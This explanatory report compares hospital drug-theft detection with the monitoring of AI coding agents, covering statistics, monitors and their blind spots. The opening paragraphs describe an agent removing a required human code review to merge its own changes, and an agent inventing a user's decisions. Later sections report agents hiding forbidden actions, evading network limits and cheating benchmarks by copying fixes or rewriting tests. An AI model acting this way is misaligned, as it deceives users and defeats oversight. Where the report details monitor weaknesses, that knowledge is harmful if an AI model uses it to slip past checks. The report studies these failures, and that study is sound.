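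In one example of evasion, a repository required a person to review changes before they were merged into the main code. The agent removed the requirement, merged its own changes and then restored the requirement. In an example of overselling, an agent asked the user sixteen questions through a faulty tool and received only blank answers. It then made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file, where other agents would treat them as settled.

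A language model judged every transcript against written criteria. While developing the criteria, the researchers had a second model argue against each severe finding and reviewed the disagreements themselves. Honest mistakes and anything uncertain did not count as severe, so the rates should be fairly conservative. Omissions were harder to judge than actions, because establishing that an agent never ran a required review meant checking the entire transcript.

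The 1.9% figure depends heavily on which users and sessions were studied. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Many other sessions had no review or monitoring for an agent to evade. If, hypothetically, only a quarter of the sessions had such a check, the rate among those sessions would be 7.6%. The study also doesn't support a ranking of models, because developers used different models for different work.

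Anthropic reports far lower numbers in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of that model. Most come from monitoring use of the model by Anthropic's own staff, and the last two come from a review of the model's training.

| Behaviour | Rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a restriction to complete a task | Under 0.01% | Model response |
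| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably wanted | Under 0.01% | Model response |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% | Model response |
| Unauthorised transfer of data | Under 0.0002% | Model response |
| Apparently recognising an action as forbidden, then hiding it | Under 0.001% | Interaction |
| Clear cover-ups that the stored-log monitors found | Under 1 in a million | Claude Code transcript |
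| Trying to get around network restrictions during training | About 0.05% | Training episode |
| Succeeding in getting around them | About 0.01% | Training episode |

Two of the rows give upper limits for cover-ups, and one limit is ten times the other. Both can be true because they are only maximums and they count different things. Most of the serious incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic found no clear cover-ups by the final version. It warns that the rate may be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

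The 1.9% in the coding study is almost 200 times Anthropic's 0.01% for getting around restrictions, but most of that gap could come from the units rather than from Anthropic's staff seeing less of this behaviour. *SWE-chat* has about 355,000 tool calls in 6,000 sessions, or 59 per session. If each affected session contained one severe act of evasion, the rate would be about 0.03% of tool calls, three times Anthropic's limit. If the unit is instead every transcript entry, of which the *SWE-chat* dataset card lists 2.7 million, the same cases amount to 0.004%.

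The two results are not comparable even after converting the units. A model response is not quite the same as a tool call, since one response can contain several calls or none. The coding study counted skipped reviews, while many of Anthropic's cases involved agents looking for credentials or permissions they lacked. The users, tasks and models also differed.

The searches also had different purposes. The coding study applied the same criteria to every session to estimate a rate, while Anthropic built its monitors to find the most dangerous actions. According to the company's April risk report, the second stage discards 95% of the alerts from the fuller of its two monitors, and people then read about 50 trajectories a week, which Anthropic does not present as a random sample. The monitor flagged two incidents in which the model unintentionally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but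 the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it concentrates on higher-risk behaviour. "Under 0.01%" is therefore an upper limit on the rate the system detected, and the true rate could be higher.

Rates reported as maximums also make it hard to see a trend. Anthropic reports a rate of under 0.01% of monitored responses for a later model, Claude Opus 5, and the same limit for Claude Mythos 5.1. The true rate could have risen or fallen tenfold between the two models without changing the published figure. The number of cases and the number of responses checked would be much more informative.

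### Reading a random sample of what the monitor passed

All these figures leave out cases nobody noticed. The most direct way to estimate the number of such cases is to have people closely examine a random sample of the records that raised no alert.

Suppose a developer's monitor checks 100,000 trajectories and flags 1,000, of which 90 are real cases. Reviewers then read 2,000 of the 99,000 unflagged trajectories, chosen at random, and find two more. Two in 2,000 is 0.1%, so the best estimate is that the monitor missed 99 cases. It caught 90 out of about 189, so its sensitivity is about 48%.

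That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on two cases. A 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from 12 to about 360, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 88% down to 20%. The reviewers could narrow the range by reading many more trajectories. Alternatively, they could read a larger share of the sessions where misbehaviour seems most likely, such as those in which the agent ran into a restriction, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

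The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise misbehaviour whenever they see it. If they notice only half of the cases in their sample, the true number missed is about twice the estimate. Hospitals that audit nurses at random have the same problem, because a nurse's account still balances if she records stolen drugs as waste. The audit therefore has to check more than whether the records balance, perhaps by testing the contents of discarded syringes or asking patients about their pain. Auditing 500 nurses by hand would also take at least 2,000 hours at the speeds the ten hospitals reported, compared with about 80 to 250 hours with joined records.

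### When the sample contains no cases

When misbehaviour is rare, sampling often finds no cases. This limits how high the rate can plausibly be, though it does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Finding no cases in *n* samples therefore puts the rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

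Suppose a hospital thoroughly audits 300 randomly chosen nurses and finds no theft. The rule puts the rate below 3/300, or 1%. This result would be strong evidence against 10% of the hospital's nurses stealing, but it could not distinguish a rate of 0.19% from one of 0.9%. At 0.19%, the hospital would have had a better than even chance of finding nothing.

The limit also depends on the audit's sensitivity. If the audit detects a share *s* of the thieves it examines, the limit becomes 3/(*sn*), so it rises from 1% to 2% if the audit detects only half of them. If the sample is clustered, *n* should be the effective sample size, which also weakens the result. The sample has to be random too. If the hospital audits only nurses who volunteer, the result is very weak evidence about the others.

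Under the rule, if people read 50 randomly chosen agent trajectories a week for a year and found no misbehaviour, they could put its rate below about 0.12%. To put it below one in a million, they would have to read three million trajectories and find none, which would take more than 1,100 years at that pace. Only software could read that many, and the limit would then be only as reliable as the software's ability to recognise misbehaviour.

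Over five months, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, monitored tens of millions of trajectories from coding agents that its own staff used, according to the trade publication IT Brief UK. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 10 million, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 million for the rate of the most severe cases. But this calculation assumes that the monitor detects every such case. If it detected only one in ten, the limit would be 3 in a million, and for misbehaviour that it could not detect at all, the result would set no limit. The result also applies only to the models and tasks monitored in those five months.

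### Comparing two ways of finding cases

A hospital may learn of a thief from its records or from one of the thief's colleagues. If these two channels work independently, the hospital can use their overlap to estimate how many cases both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many in a second catch have marks.

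Suppose that over several years a hospital's record searches identify 20 thieves and tips from colleagues identify 12, with 6 people on both lists. The record searches found 6 of the 12 people whom colleagues reported, so their sensitivity seems to be about 50%. If 20 is half of the total, there were 40 thieves. The hospital knows of 26 (20 + 12 − 6), so it has missed about 14. In general,

estimated total = (number found by the first channel × number found by the second) / number found by both.

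The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. A common correction for small samples lowers it to 38, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 53.

The weak point is the assumption that the channels are independent. Careless thieves tend to leave odd records and also to look impaired at work, so both channels tend to find the same people. Suppose a hospital system has 20 careless thieves and 80 careful ones, and each channel catches 80% of the careless thieves and 5% of the careful ones. Each channel would find 20 people, about 13 of them would be on both lists, and the formula would give a total of 31. That estimate would leave out more than two-thirds of the thieves, nearly all of them careful.

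The estimate can also be too high. If the hospital suspends a nurse as soon as a colleague reports them, the record search may never have enough data to flag that nurse, which makes the overlap between the two lists too small. Both lists must also cover the same staff over the same period and include only confirmed cases, since a false accusation on one list will rarely match anything on the other.

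For AI developers, reports from staff can serve as the second channel. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported, according to IT Brief UK. Applied to that result, the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing. But staff are most likely to report what is easy to see, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to catch too. The number of reports also matters. If there were only ten, the monitor could have caught all ten and still be missing about a quarter of such cases.

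At Anthropic, the two channels only partly overlapped. Anthropic reports that the monitoring system found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected, but it missed the two job deletions, which the other channel found. There are probably other incidents that neither channel found. Anthropic has not published how many incidents each channel found or how many both found, and without those counts nobody outside the company can estimate how many remain undetected.

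## Choosing what counts as suspicious

Hospital investigators and AI developers cannot read every record, so they have to decide which ones a monitor should flag. They can write fixed rules, compare each person or agent with its peers, train a model on labelled cases, or search for patterns nobody has described in advance. These methods fail in different ways, so one may catch a case that another misses.

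### Fixed rules

A fixed rule flags every record that meets a stated condition. For example, Knight and colleagues counted waste as late if a nurse recorded it more than four hours after taking the drug from the cabinet. That rule flags a delay of four hours and ten minutes but not one of three hours and fifty minutes, though the risk is practically the same. *Identify drug diversion*, a page from the monitoring software vendor Imprivata, recommends investigating when one user logs in at two workstations within minutes. That could mean theft with a borrowed password, or just sloppy practice.

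Rules take very little computation to run, and anyone can see why a rule flagged a record. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write code to process tables of data. After each agent finishes, a rule-based monitor checks how many rows have disappeared. A loss of 30% triggers a warning, and a loss of 90% counts as critical. The developers tuned these limits on 30 tasks, where losing 90% of the rows always led to wrong answers later. On other tasks, a loss that large might be harmless. For example, an agent that correctly turns a year of daily sales into monthly totals removes about 97% of the rows.

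Rules that search for words can also match sentences with a different meaning. Dar (2026), in *Taxi*, a report on a system for analysing agent logs, gives the example of a search meant to find agents concluding that a program makes its input safe, which also matches a sentence explaining that the program blocks only one type of attack. A rule written for one agent also may not work for another, because agents have different tools. If one agent edits files with a dedicated editing tool and another uses typed commands, a rule that watches the editing tool will miss every change the second agent makes. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, gives the need to adapt rules by hand as one reason newer monitors use language models instead.

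Simple rules are still useful when there are too many logs for slower methods. After reporting three incidents in July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its search, run by AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, earlier incident from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Investigators can use these signs to decide which transcripts to examine more closely, although an IP address doesn't show that the model did anything wrong.

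This scan was possible because Anthropic already knew what to look for. A rule can't flag something nobody thought to write down, and people who know the rule can change their behaviour to avoid it.

### Comparing a nurse with colleagues

A hospital can compare each person's records with everyone else's instead of fixing a limit in advance. *Validation of a System to Detect Scheduled Drug Diversion* (Epstein, Gratch and colleagues, 2011) tested this approach on anaesthesia staff at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia. Every month, the system downloaded the controlled-drug transactions from the department's dispensing carts and counted each person's "atypical" ones, such as a withdrawal for a patient who had already left the operating room. If someone's count was more than two standard deviations above normal, a reviewer examined that person's records by hand.

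Over four years, the system led the department to two staff members who were stealing drugs, according to Newswise's *Data from Drug-Dispensing Carts Can Lead to Identification of Drug Abusers* (2011), a press release about the study. Nobody had suspected either of them, and one had exploited a weakness in the cart's software. Both eventually admitted the theft and entered treatment. The department also used the system to check two people it knew were taking recreational drugs outside work, and found no evidence that they were stealing.

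The system also flagged a person who turned out to be keeping careless records. This was the only false positive that a quick look at the records couldn't explain, though the press release calls it the only false positive. The release doesn't say how many other flags reviewers dismissed quickly, so the system's precision is unknown. The number of thieves it missed is also unknown. Still, finding two unsuspected thieves is good evidence that the method can work.

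A standard deviation measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its mean. Suppose ten nurses on a ward withdraw 38, 42, 45, 47, 50, 52, 53, 55, 58 and 90 doses of an opioid in a month. The mean is 53. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1,854, so

standard deviation = √(1,854 / (10 − 1)) ≈ 14.4.

The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, or about 82 doses. The nurse who withdrew 90 is over it.

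Suppose the nurse who withdrew 58 doses had also been stealing and had withdrawn 90 instead. The mean rises to 56 and the standard deviation to 18.5, so the limit becomes 93. Neither nurse gets a flag, because each one's theft raises the limit applied to the other.

In a very small group, even a lone thief can't exceed the limit. If four nurses withdraw 50 doses each and a fifth withdraws 500, the mean is 140, the standard deviation is 201 and the limit is 542. In a group of *n* people, nobody can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations above the mean, which is 1.79 for a group of five. A hospital can avoid this by comparing each nurse with the average of the others, or with the ward's figures from earlier months. But an average of four people is still only a rough guide to what is normal.

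The 90 doses might also have an innocent cause. At five doses a shift, a nurse who works 18 shifts withdraws 90 doses and a nurse who works ten withdraws 50. Monthly totals can also hide theft because they don't account for the number of shifts worked. A part-time nurse who withdraws 50 doses in five shifts is taking twice as many per shift as these colleagues, but the monthly total looks average. Counting doses per shift solves both problems.

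Differences between patients are harder to correct for. The *Controlled Substance Administration Review Guidance Document*, written for care homes, recommends a thorough review of anyone two or more standard deviations from the mean. It also warns that some nurses treat pain more actively than others, and that some are on duty when residents are in the most pain, such as during wound dressing.

*Drug diversion detection* (Perry and Vandenhouten, 2019) describes how a health system in the American Midwest tried to allow for such differences. Its software set separate limits for each unit and took account of whether a nurse worked full-time or part-time and of the past records of the nurse and the department. A full-time nurse in surgical intensive care could withdraw far more drugs than a part-time nurse in rehabilitation without raising a flag. In the preliminary results, documentation problems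 still caused more flags than anything else. Two nurses met the criteria for a drug test, and both tested negative.

These adjustments have drawbacks. Dividing staff by unit, shift and contract can produce groups too small for reliable comparisons. Using a nurse's own past as the baseline can make a long-running theft look normal. Even a well-chosen comparison group may not help much on a ward where patients need high doses, because a user who dispenses more than colleagues is harder to notice there, as Imprivata points out.

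The care-home guidance suggests a more promising comparison, between the pain scores that different nurses record for the same residents. It says nurses who steal often agree with their colleagues about residents who have no controlled drugs prescribed, but record scores that differ widely from theirs for residents who do. Comparing the two groups of residents accounts for a nurse's general tendency to rate pain high or low. The guidance gives no data on how well this method works.

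### Warning signs and trained hospital models

A trained model combines many weak signs into a single score. People first label a set of past records as suspicious or ordinary, and the model learns which signs separate the two groups. The table lists the main signs Knight and colleagues used, how each might point to theft, and an innocent explanation for each.

| Warning sign | How theft could cause it | How it could happen innocently |
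|---|---|---|
| Late waste or late administration | Someone used the delay to swap or tamper with the drug | The nurse was busy, or no witness was free |
| No administration charted | The nurse kept the dose | The nurse forgot to chart it |
| Whole dose wasted | The waste entry is false | The patient refused the drug |
| Several doses wasted together | The waste entries are false | The nurse caught up on paperwork |
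| Drug handed to someone else | Someone swapped or tampered with it during the handoff | A shift ended |
| Wrong drug charted, or drugs given in the wrong order | The administration record is false | The nurse made a charting error |

All of these signs are indirect. The records can show that someone had an opportunity to take a drug, or that an entry is missing or odd, but none shows anyone taking one. Even a whole dose recorded as waste might have been discarded. *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste* (Liu, Grothusen and Falk, 2024) describes software that looks for a repeated pattern of wasting full vials that could have been returned to stock. A pattern is stronger evidence than a single entry, but it might only reflect a nurse's habit. The software also compares the timing of each person's waste with that of peers in similar cases, so it combines a trained model with peer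 comparison.

A model might combine the signs by multiplying the odds of theft by a factor for each one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the odds for an ordinary entry are 1 to 400, and that late waste multiplies them by 3, a missing administration by 7 and a wasted whole dose by 4. An entry with only late waste then has odds of 3 to 400, a probability below 1%, while an entry with all three signs has odds of 84 to 400, a probability of about 17%.

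But the signs overlap. If a patient refuses a drug and the nurse wastes all of it, the record will show both a full waste and no administration. Unless the model has learned that these occur together, it will count one innocent event as two pieces of evidence.

A model also depends on its labels, and hospitals have very few confirmed thefts to learn from. Knight and colleagues used none in training. They first surveyed experienced investigators about warning signs and labelled records according to the answers, but the resulting model seemed accurate largely because it reproduced the survey. They then switched to a simpler rule that labelled transactions in the 98th percentile as high-risk. The model agreed with those labels more than 95% of the time, which measures only how well it learned the rule. The 22 known thieves served as a separate test of whether it could recognise theft.

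Investigators at these hospitals now record whether each alert was correct, which gives the model better labels for later training, but only for the cases it flagged. If a nurse steals in a way that never raises an alert, nobody labels those records as theft and the model can't learn from them. The successor to the software in the study weighs more than 60 signs from over seven data sources, according to *Simplify drug diversion monitoring and compliance*, a page by its vendor, Wolters Kluwer, but adding signs wouldn't supply the missing labels.

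### Models that read an agent's session

Developers can train a detector on agent sessions in much the same way. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained several detectors to separate normal sessions from ones in which an attacker had altered the inputs or outputs of the agent's tools. Some detectors used only metadata, such as which tool the agent called and how long the response was. Others also used the text of each call and response, converted into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning).

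Metadata was a weak guide, and detectors did much better with the text. An agent that reads a file and then sends an email uses the same two tools whether it is sending a report to a client or a list of passwords to a stranger.

Like a hospital model, a detector may learn something other than what its developer intended. Zavrak found that detectors could memorise which tasks tended to involve attacks. In the main dataset, all the attacked sessions came from one language model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so a detector might partly have learned to recognise that one model's style. The labels also mark interference by outsiders, which may look quite different from misbehaviour that starts with the agent.

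*TrajAD* (2026) uses a small language model trained to read an agent's whole trajectory and find the step where it went wrong. The agent can then go back to that step instead of starting again. Reading the whole trajectory helps because some actions look reasonable on their own. An agent that opens the same file twice may be checking its work, but one that opens it thirty times is probably stuck. *TrajAD* mostly looks for mistakes like this, rather than deception.

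A general-purpose language model can check a log for suspicious actions without special training, using written instructions from the developer about what to look for. It can judge things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether deleting a folder was part of what the user asked for. The same instructions also work for agents with different tools. Running the model is expensive, so monitors that watch an agent while it works often read the log only at intervals. *Cadence* describes one that checks after a fixed number of steps, whatever the agent is doing. If it checked every ten steps, it wouldn't see a harmful action at step 11 until step 20.

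These monitors do better when they can read the agent's reasoning. *EPISTEME* (2026) cites research on reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing the task as intended. A weaker model that read a coding agent's reasoning caught far more reward hacking than one that read only the agent's actions. But *EPISTEME* also cites evidence that the reasons a model writes down may not be its real ones.

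A language model can also miss misbehaviour that it hasn't learned to recognise. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix faults in real software. Some agents copied the correct fix from the project's version history. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's command to read that history, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem once they described the trick, so the developer had to know about the trick before the monitor could catch it. This was only one trial, and the model judged a single action, which is routine in most projects. A newer model might do better.

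### Searching for unfamiliar patterns

One way to find something new is to look for sessions that are unlike the rest, but this can miss a single bad step in a long session. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a detector that turned each step of a trajectory into an embedding, averaged the embeddings and looked for unusual averages. It failed because one bad step in 50 contributes only 2% of the average, so the trajectory still looks normal. Detection improved when each trajectory was compared with the task the agent had been given.

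Sessions that do stand out are often innocent. Dar had four language models review 2,737 possible security faults in software and looked for the runs with the least likely sequences of steps. In most of these runs, the model had searched unusual places, such as test files and templates, and correctly concluded that the code in question wasn't part of the working product.

*Hodoscope* is a tool for finding behaviour that is common in one group and rare in others. The groups might be different models doing the same tasks, or one model under different conditions.

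1. A language model summarises each action in general terms, leaving out file names and other details of the project.
2. The software turns each summary into an embedding.
3. It places the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. At each point on the map, it calculates how densely one group's actions are packed and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
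5. A person reads examples from the areas with the largest differences and decides whether anything is wrong.

If every model spends a fifth of its actions running tests, that area of the map scores close to zero. The area for reading version history stands out if one model does this often and the others rarely do, even though nobody has programmed the software to treat it as possible cheating.

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three collections with more than 63,000 actions in total. The most important result came from Commit0, a test in which an agent must rewrite a software library after most of its code has been removed. Among 15 models, MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for reading the version history, where it was copying the original code. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the organisers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and its average running time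 rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, so the test probably had 16 tasks, and each of these models succeeded at two fewer, which could be luck for any one of them. MiniMax-M2.5 seems to have dropped from eight successes to three. That drop and its longer running time both suggest that it had been taking a shortcut.

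The other two collections contained already known problems. One, the records of a model called iQuest-Coder-V1, contained the SWE-bench trick. The other came from ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass tasks only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's behaviour on the impossible tasks with its behaviour on the normal versions, and found that it rewrote tests and added code to handle particular tests.

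The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case.

| Collection | Share of actions that were clear misbehaviour | *Hodoscope* | Same tool without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where misbehaviour was rarest. In the other two collections, misbehaviour was common enough to form a dense cluster within its group, and a reviewer could have found it almost as quickly by starting with the densest areas. The counts also assume that the reviewer starts with the right group. On Commit0, a reviewer who didn't know which model to suspect might have to read a few actions from each of the 15 models, though reading four from each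 would mean only 60 actions.

The summaries account for most of the cost. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so ten million would cost around $30,000. Cheaper models found the first case almost as quickly. Leaving out the summaries slowed detection more, particularly on SWE-bench, where the average number of actions needed to find the first case rose from 3 to 31. Without summaries, the software may group actions by project rather than by what the agent was doing.

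Misbehaviour in ordinary use may be much rarer than 1.1%. OpenAI's monitor raised moderate alerts on only about 1,000 conversations among tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, according to IT Brief UK. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that misbehaviour in only a few trajectories may not form a visible cluster, so *Hodoscope* is better at finding repeated misbehaviour than a single serious act.

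Once someone has found a new habit, a developer can add it to another monitor's instructions. Zhong and colleagues gave several language models six examples of cheating from ImpossibleBench. At a 5% false-positive rate, the examples raised the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%. But GPT-5.4-mini, which was the stronger monitor without them, fell from 86% to 58%. The researchers suggest that the examples may have led it to focus on those tricks rather than use its broader judgement. A developer should check that new examples help before relying on them.

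### Who an agent's peers are

Nurses are usually compared with colleagues who do similar work on the same unit, which can hide a habit that the whole unit shares. In the health system that Perry and Vandenhouten describe, nurses in some areas took opioids out of the cabinet before assessing the patient's pain. Some then forgot to return the drugs they didn't need, which caused miscounts. A nurse in one of those areas would look normal compared with immediate colleagues but unusual compared with nurses elsewhere.

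This problem is much worse for AI agents because copies of one model tend to share its faults. Suppose a new version disables failing tests in 3% of its sessions. Comparing one batch of copies with another would show nothing unusual, because both have the same 3% rate. If the previous version did it in 0.5% of sessions on the same tasks, comparing the two versions would reveal the increase.

The tasks have to match because they strongly affect what an agent does. Comparing versions that do different work is like comparing intensive care with rehabilitation. Dar measured how similar two runs were in their mix of behaviours, on a scale where 1 means an identical mix. Two different models working on the same possible security fault scored 0.58 on average, while one model working on two different faults scored 0.29 and unrelated runs scored 0.23. So the best peers for an agent's run may be other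 models' runs on the same task, rather than the same model's runs on other tasks.

Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. The four models in Dar's study came from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All four gave the wrong verdict on 574 of the 2,737 possible faults, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Almost half of the 574 came from one software project, where the answer key may be wrong. Without that project, the models still shared 309 errors, against about 65 expected. A monitor that looked for disagreement between the models would have missed all of these shared errors.

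Models that disagree may still act alike. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order and searched for the same pattern, but one reported a security fault and the other dismissed it. Across the study, pairs of models that reached opposite verdicts behaved almost as similarly as pairs that agreed. A monitor that compares only agents' actions will therefore miss many errors of judgement.

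| What the developer compares | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one version on the same task | A session that went wrong | A fault that every copy shares |
| A new version and an older one on the same tasks | A fault that is new | A fault that both versions have |
| Models from different developers on the same tasks | A fault specific to one developer's models | A fault common to all of them |
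| One version under different conditions | Misbehaviour that one condition encourages | Misbehaviour that is equally common in both |
| An agent's actions and its written permissions | Any recorded breach, even if every copy commits it | Harm that the permissions don't rule out |

Only the comparison with written permissions works without a better-behaved group. Dar gives an example from real use in which users had told an agent to investigate one target and nothing else. The software grouped similar steps from many runs, and one group consisted of steps outside that limit. Each run had completed its task, so the results showed no problem, and comparing the runs with one another might have made the extra exploration look normal. It was recognisable as a breach because the users had stated the limit in advance.

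## Testing a detector before relying on it

Knight and colleagues ran the main published test of a drug-theft detector at ten US hospitals. The software flagged all 22 known thieves, on average 160 days before the hospitals began investigating them. Two of the paper's authors came from Invistics, the software's vendor, and three worked for health systems that took part. The study is more careful than most vendors' claims, but its best-known figures don't measure how well the software detects theft.

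### What the ten-hospital study measured

In the first part of the study, the researchers trained a model on 60% of a sample to sort drug movements into high and low risk, then tested it on the other 40%. In the test, it had an accuracy of 96.3%, a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 95.9%.

They then ran the finished model over the 27.9 million past movements without knowing which nurses were the 22 known thieves. The movements came from 20,796 nurses, pharmacy staff and anaesthesia staff. For each thief, they compared the date of the software's first high-risk alert with the date the hospital started investigating. The last column of the table comes from the individual dates in the paper.

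| Health system | Known thieves | Mean lead (days) | Median lead (days) | Range (days) | First alert within a month of the start of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont | 9 | 288 | 291 | 25–579 | 4 |
| Scripps | 7 | 71 | 86 | 7–144 | 4 |
| System 4 | 6 | 71 | 61 | 31–151 | 3 |
| All three | 22 | 160 | 74 | 7–579 | 11 |

The overall mean is more than twice the median because of four cases at Piedmont with leads of over 400 days. The 13 cases in the other two systems average 71 days. (The paper's text gives the Scripps mean as 91, but the seven cases average 71.)

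### Accuracy at predicting a label

The accuracy figures measure agreement with the 98th-percentile label, not with confirmed thefts. If the label marked the wrong transactions, the model learned to mark them too.

The test sample also contained far more high-risk transactions than a hospital's real records. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, so the three published figures reveal the mix. If *x* is the high-risk share of the sample,

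96.3 = 96.6*x* + 95.9(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* ≈ 0.57. Allowing for rounding, the share could be anywhere from 43% to 71%. In the hospitals' own data, a 98th-percentile label should cover about 2%.

The researchers had oversampled high-risk transactions so that the model had enough to learn from. That is sensible for training, but a test needs the real mix. In 10,000 ordinary hospital transactions, 200 would carry the high-risk label and the model would flag 193 of them. It would also flag about 402 of the other 9,800, so two-thirds of its alerts would be wrong even by the standard of the label. If the researchers oversampled before they divided the data, copies of one transaction could also have landed in both the training and the test portions, but the paper doesn't give the order.

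### How many people the software flagged

In the historical test, a thief counted as detected if the software had flagged at least one of that person's transactions. The paper doesn't report how many honest people the software also flagged, which a reader needs to know to judge this result. The authors acknowledge that they "tested sensitivity, not specificity", and say they want later versions to produce fewer alerts than the 98th-percentile cutoff did.

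If the software flagged 2% of transactions, it raised about 557,000 alerts, or 27 per clinician. If it wrongly flagged 4.1% of ordinary transactions, as the published specificity implies, the total would be nearly 1.7 million. Even at the lower figure, very few alerts would be for real thefts. The three systems with known thieves would together have had about 414,000 alerts. If each of the 22 thieves stole 100 doses and the software flagged every one, about one alert in 190 would be for a theft by a known thief.

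When alerts are this common, almost everyone gets one. Suppose a worthless detector picked 2% of transactions at random. The chance that it would flag someone with 100 transactions at least once is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

The average clinician in the study had about 1,340 transactions, so flagging transactions at random would almost certainly flag that clinician at least once. Even if each of the 22 thieves had only 172 transactions, random flagging would have an even chance of catching all of them. That the software flagged every known thief is therefore very weak evidence that it can tell thieves from honest staff.

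The test also included only 22 cases. Detecting all of them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a sensitivity as low as 87%. The hospitals had already caught all 22 by existing methods, so the test can't show whether the software would find thieves those methods miss.

### Why an early first alert proves little

The lead times have the same weakness. A detector that flags 2% of transactions at random would flag a clinician once every 50 transactions on average. Clinicians in the three systems averaged roughly 100 to 290 transactions a month, though pharmacy staff may account for a large share of these. At that rate, a typical clinician would be flagged within about two weeks of the start of the data, however long the hospital took to become suspicious.

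Flagging more people makes the lead times look better. Piedmont's data began in January 2015. If all nine thieves there had worked at the hospital from the start, a detector that flagged everybody on 1 January would have been ahead of the hospital by an average of 527 days, compared with 288 days for the software.

Half of the 22 first alerts came within a month of the start of the data, and the paper marks six of them as falling at the very beginning. It suggests that with older records the software might have detected these thefts even sooner, which could be right if the nurses were already stealing. But an alert in the first week could also be a false alarm about a nurse who began stealing a year later. The paper doesn't report when the thefts began, so nobody can tell early detections from early false alarms.

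An alert also has no effect until somebody investigates it. At a 2% rate, Piedmont's investigators would have received about 6,700 alerts in January 2015 and would have had to choose the right ones to investigate. A hospital that investigates a nurse and finds nothing may also be slower to investigate again.

### What survives

The software may still work better than random flagging, and some of the dates suggest that it does. Two of the Piedmont thieves had no alert for about 22 and 27 months after the data began, and then had one 29 and 43 days before the hospital started investigating. One Scripps nurse went five months without an alert and then got one a week before the investigation. If these nurses had been working at a normal pace all along, random flags would almost certainly have reached them much earlier. The software may have reacted to a change in what they were doing, but they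 may also have been newly hired, and the paper gives no employment dates.

The paper's most encouraging result, reported in a single sentence, is that two of the health systems used the software to identify several cases of diversion while the researchers were still analysing the first sample. This is better evidence than flagging people who had already been caught, because hospitals buy the software to find undetected thefts. It would be stronger with a count of the cases and of the innocent people investigated. The criticism also doesn't apply to the faster audits, because they depend on joining the records and not on the risk score.

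Knight and colleagues could answer most of the doubts with data they probably still have. For example, they could rank all nurses by alerts per 100 transactions and report where the 22 thieves ranked. If most were in the top 1%, the software would be very useful, even with half a million alerts.

### The missing follow-up

The researchers planned to go further. The project's grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, lists four hypotheses, including that improved algorithms would detect theft that existing methods miss, with fewer false positives, and that records from five computer systems would reveal theft that records from two could not. The 2022 paper doesn't report either comparison. It says that further research on false positives and undetected thefts was under way in the same hospitals, but no published results seem to have followed. The US National Institute on Drug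 Abuse (NIDA) funded the work, and its later account of the company's success describes only the original study.

Other sources now cite the accuracy figure without the label it was measured against. Liu and colleagues credit the method with more than 95% accuracy, specificity and sensitivity, without saying what it was detecting. NIDA writes that the system detected "drug diversion cases" with up to 96% accuracy, which is a much larger claim than the study supports. *Drugs stolen from hospitals remains a stubborn problem* (Svirnovskiy, 2024) reports that, according to industry leaders, the study helped speed up the adoption of machine learning in hospitals.

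Customers of such products do report fewer false alarms, according to Tate, Hickenlooper and Merrell (2023), who surveyed the market for the research firm KLAS. But users are better placed to notice false alarms than thefts that raise no alarm.

One such theft has become public. In March 2025, a nurse anaesthetist at Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, began taking fentanyl left over from surgery, and by June was doing so daily. The hospital uses the Invistics software, which Wolters Kluwer now sells as Sentri7 after buying Invistics in 2023. Colleagues raised concerns after seeing the nurse swaying on duty with closed eyes. The hospital then audited four months of records and found about five occasions when the software had failed to flag missing drugs, along with other mismatches between dispensing and waste, according to a state nursing board order described in CBS News' *At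 a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*.

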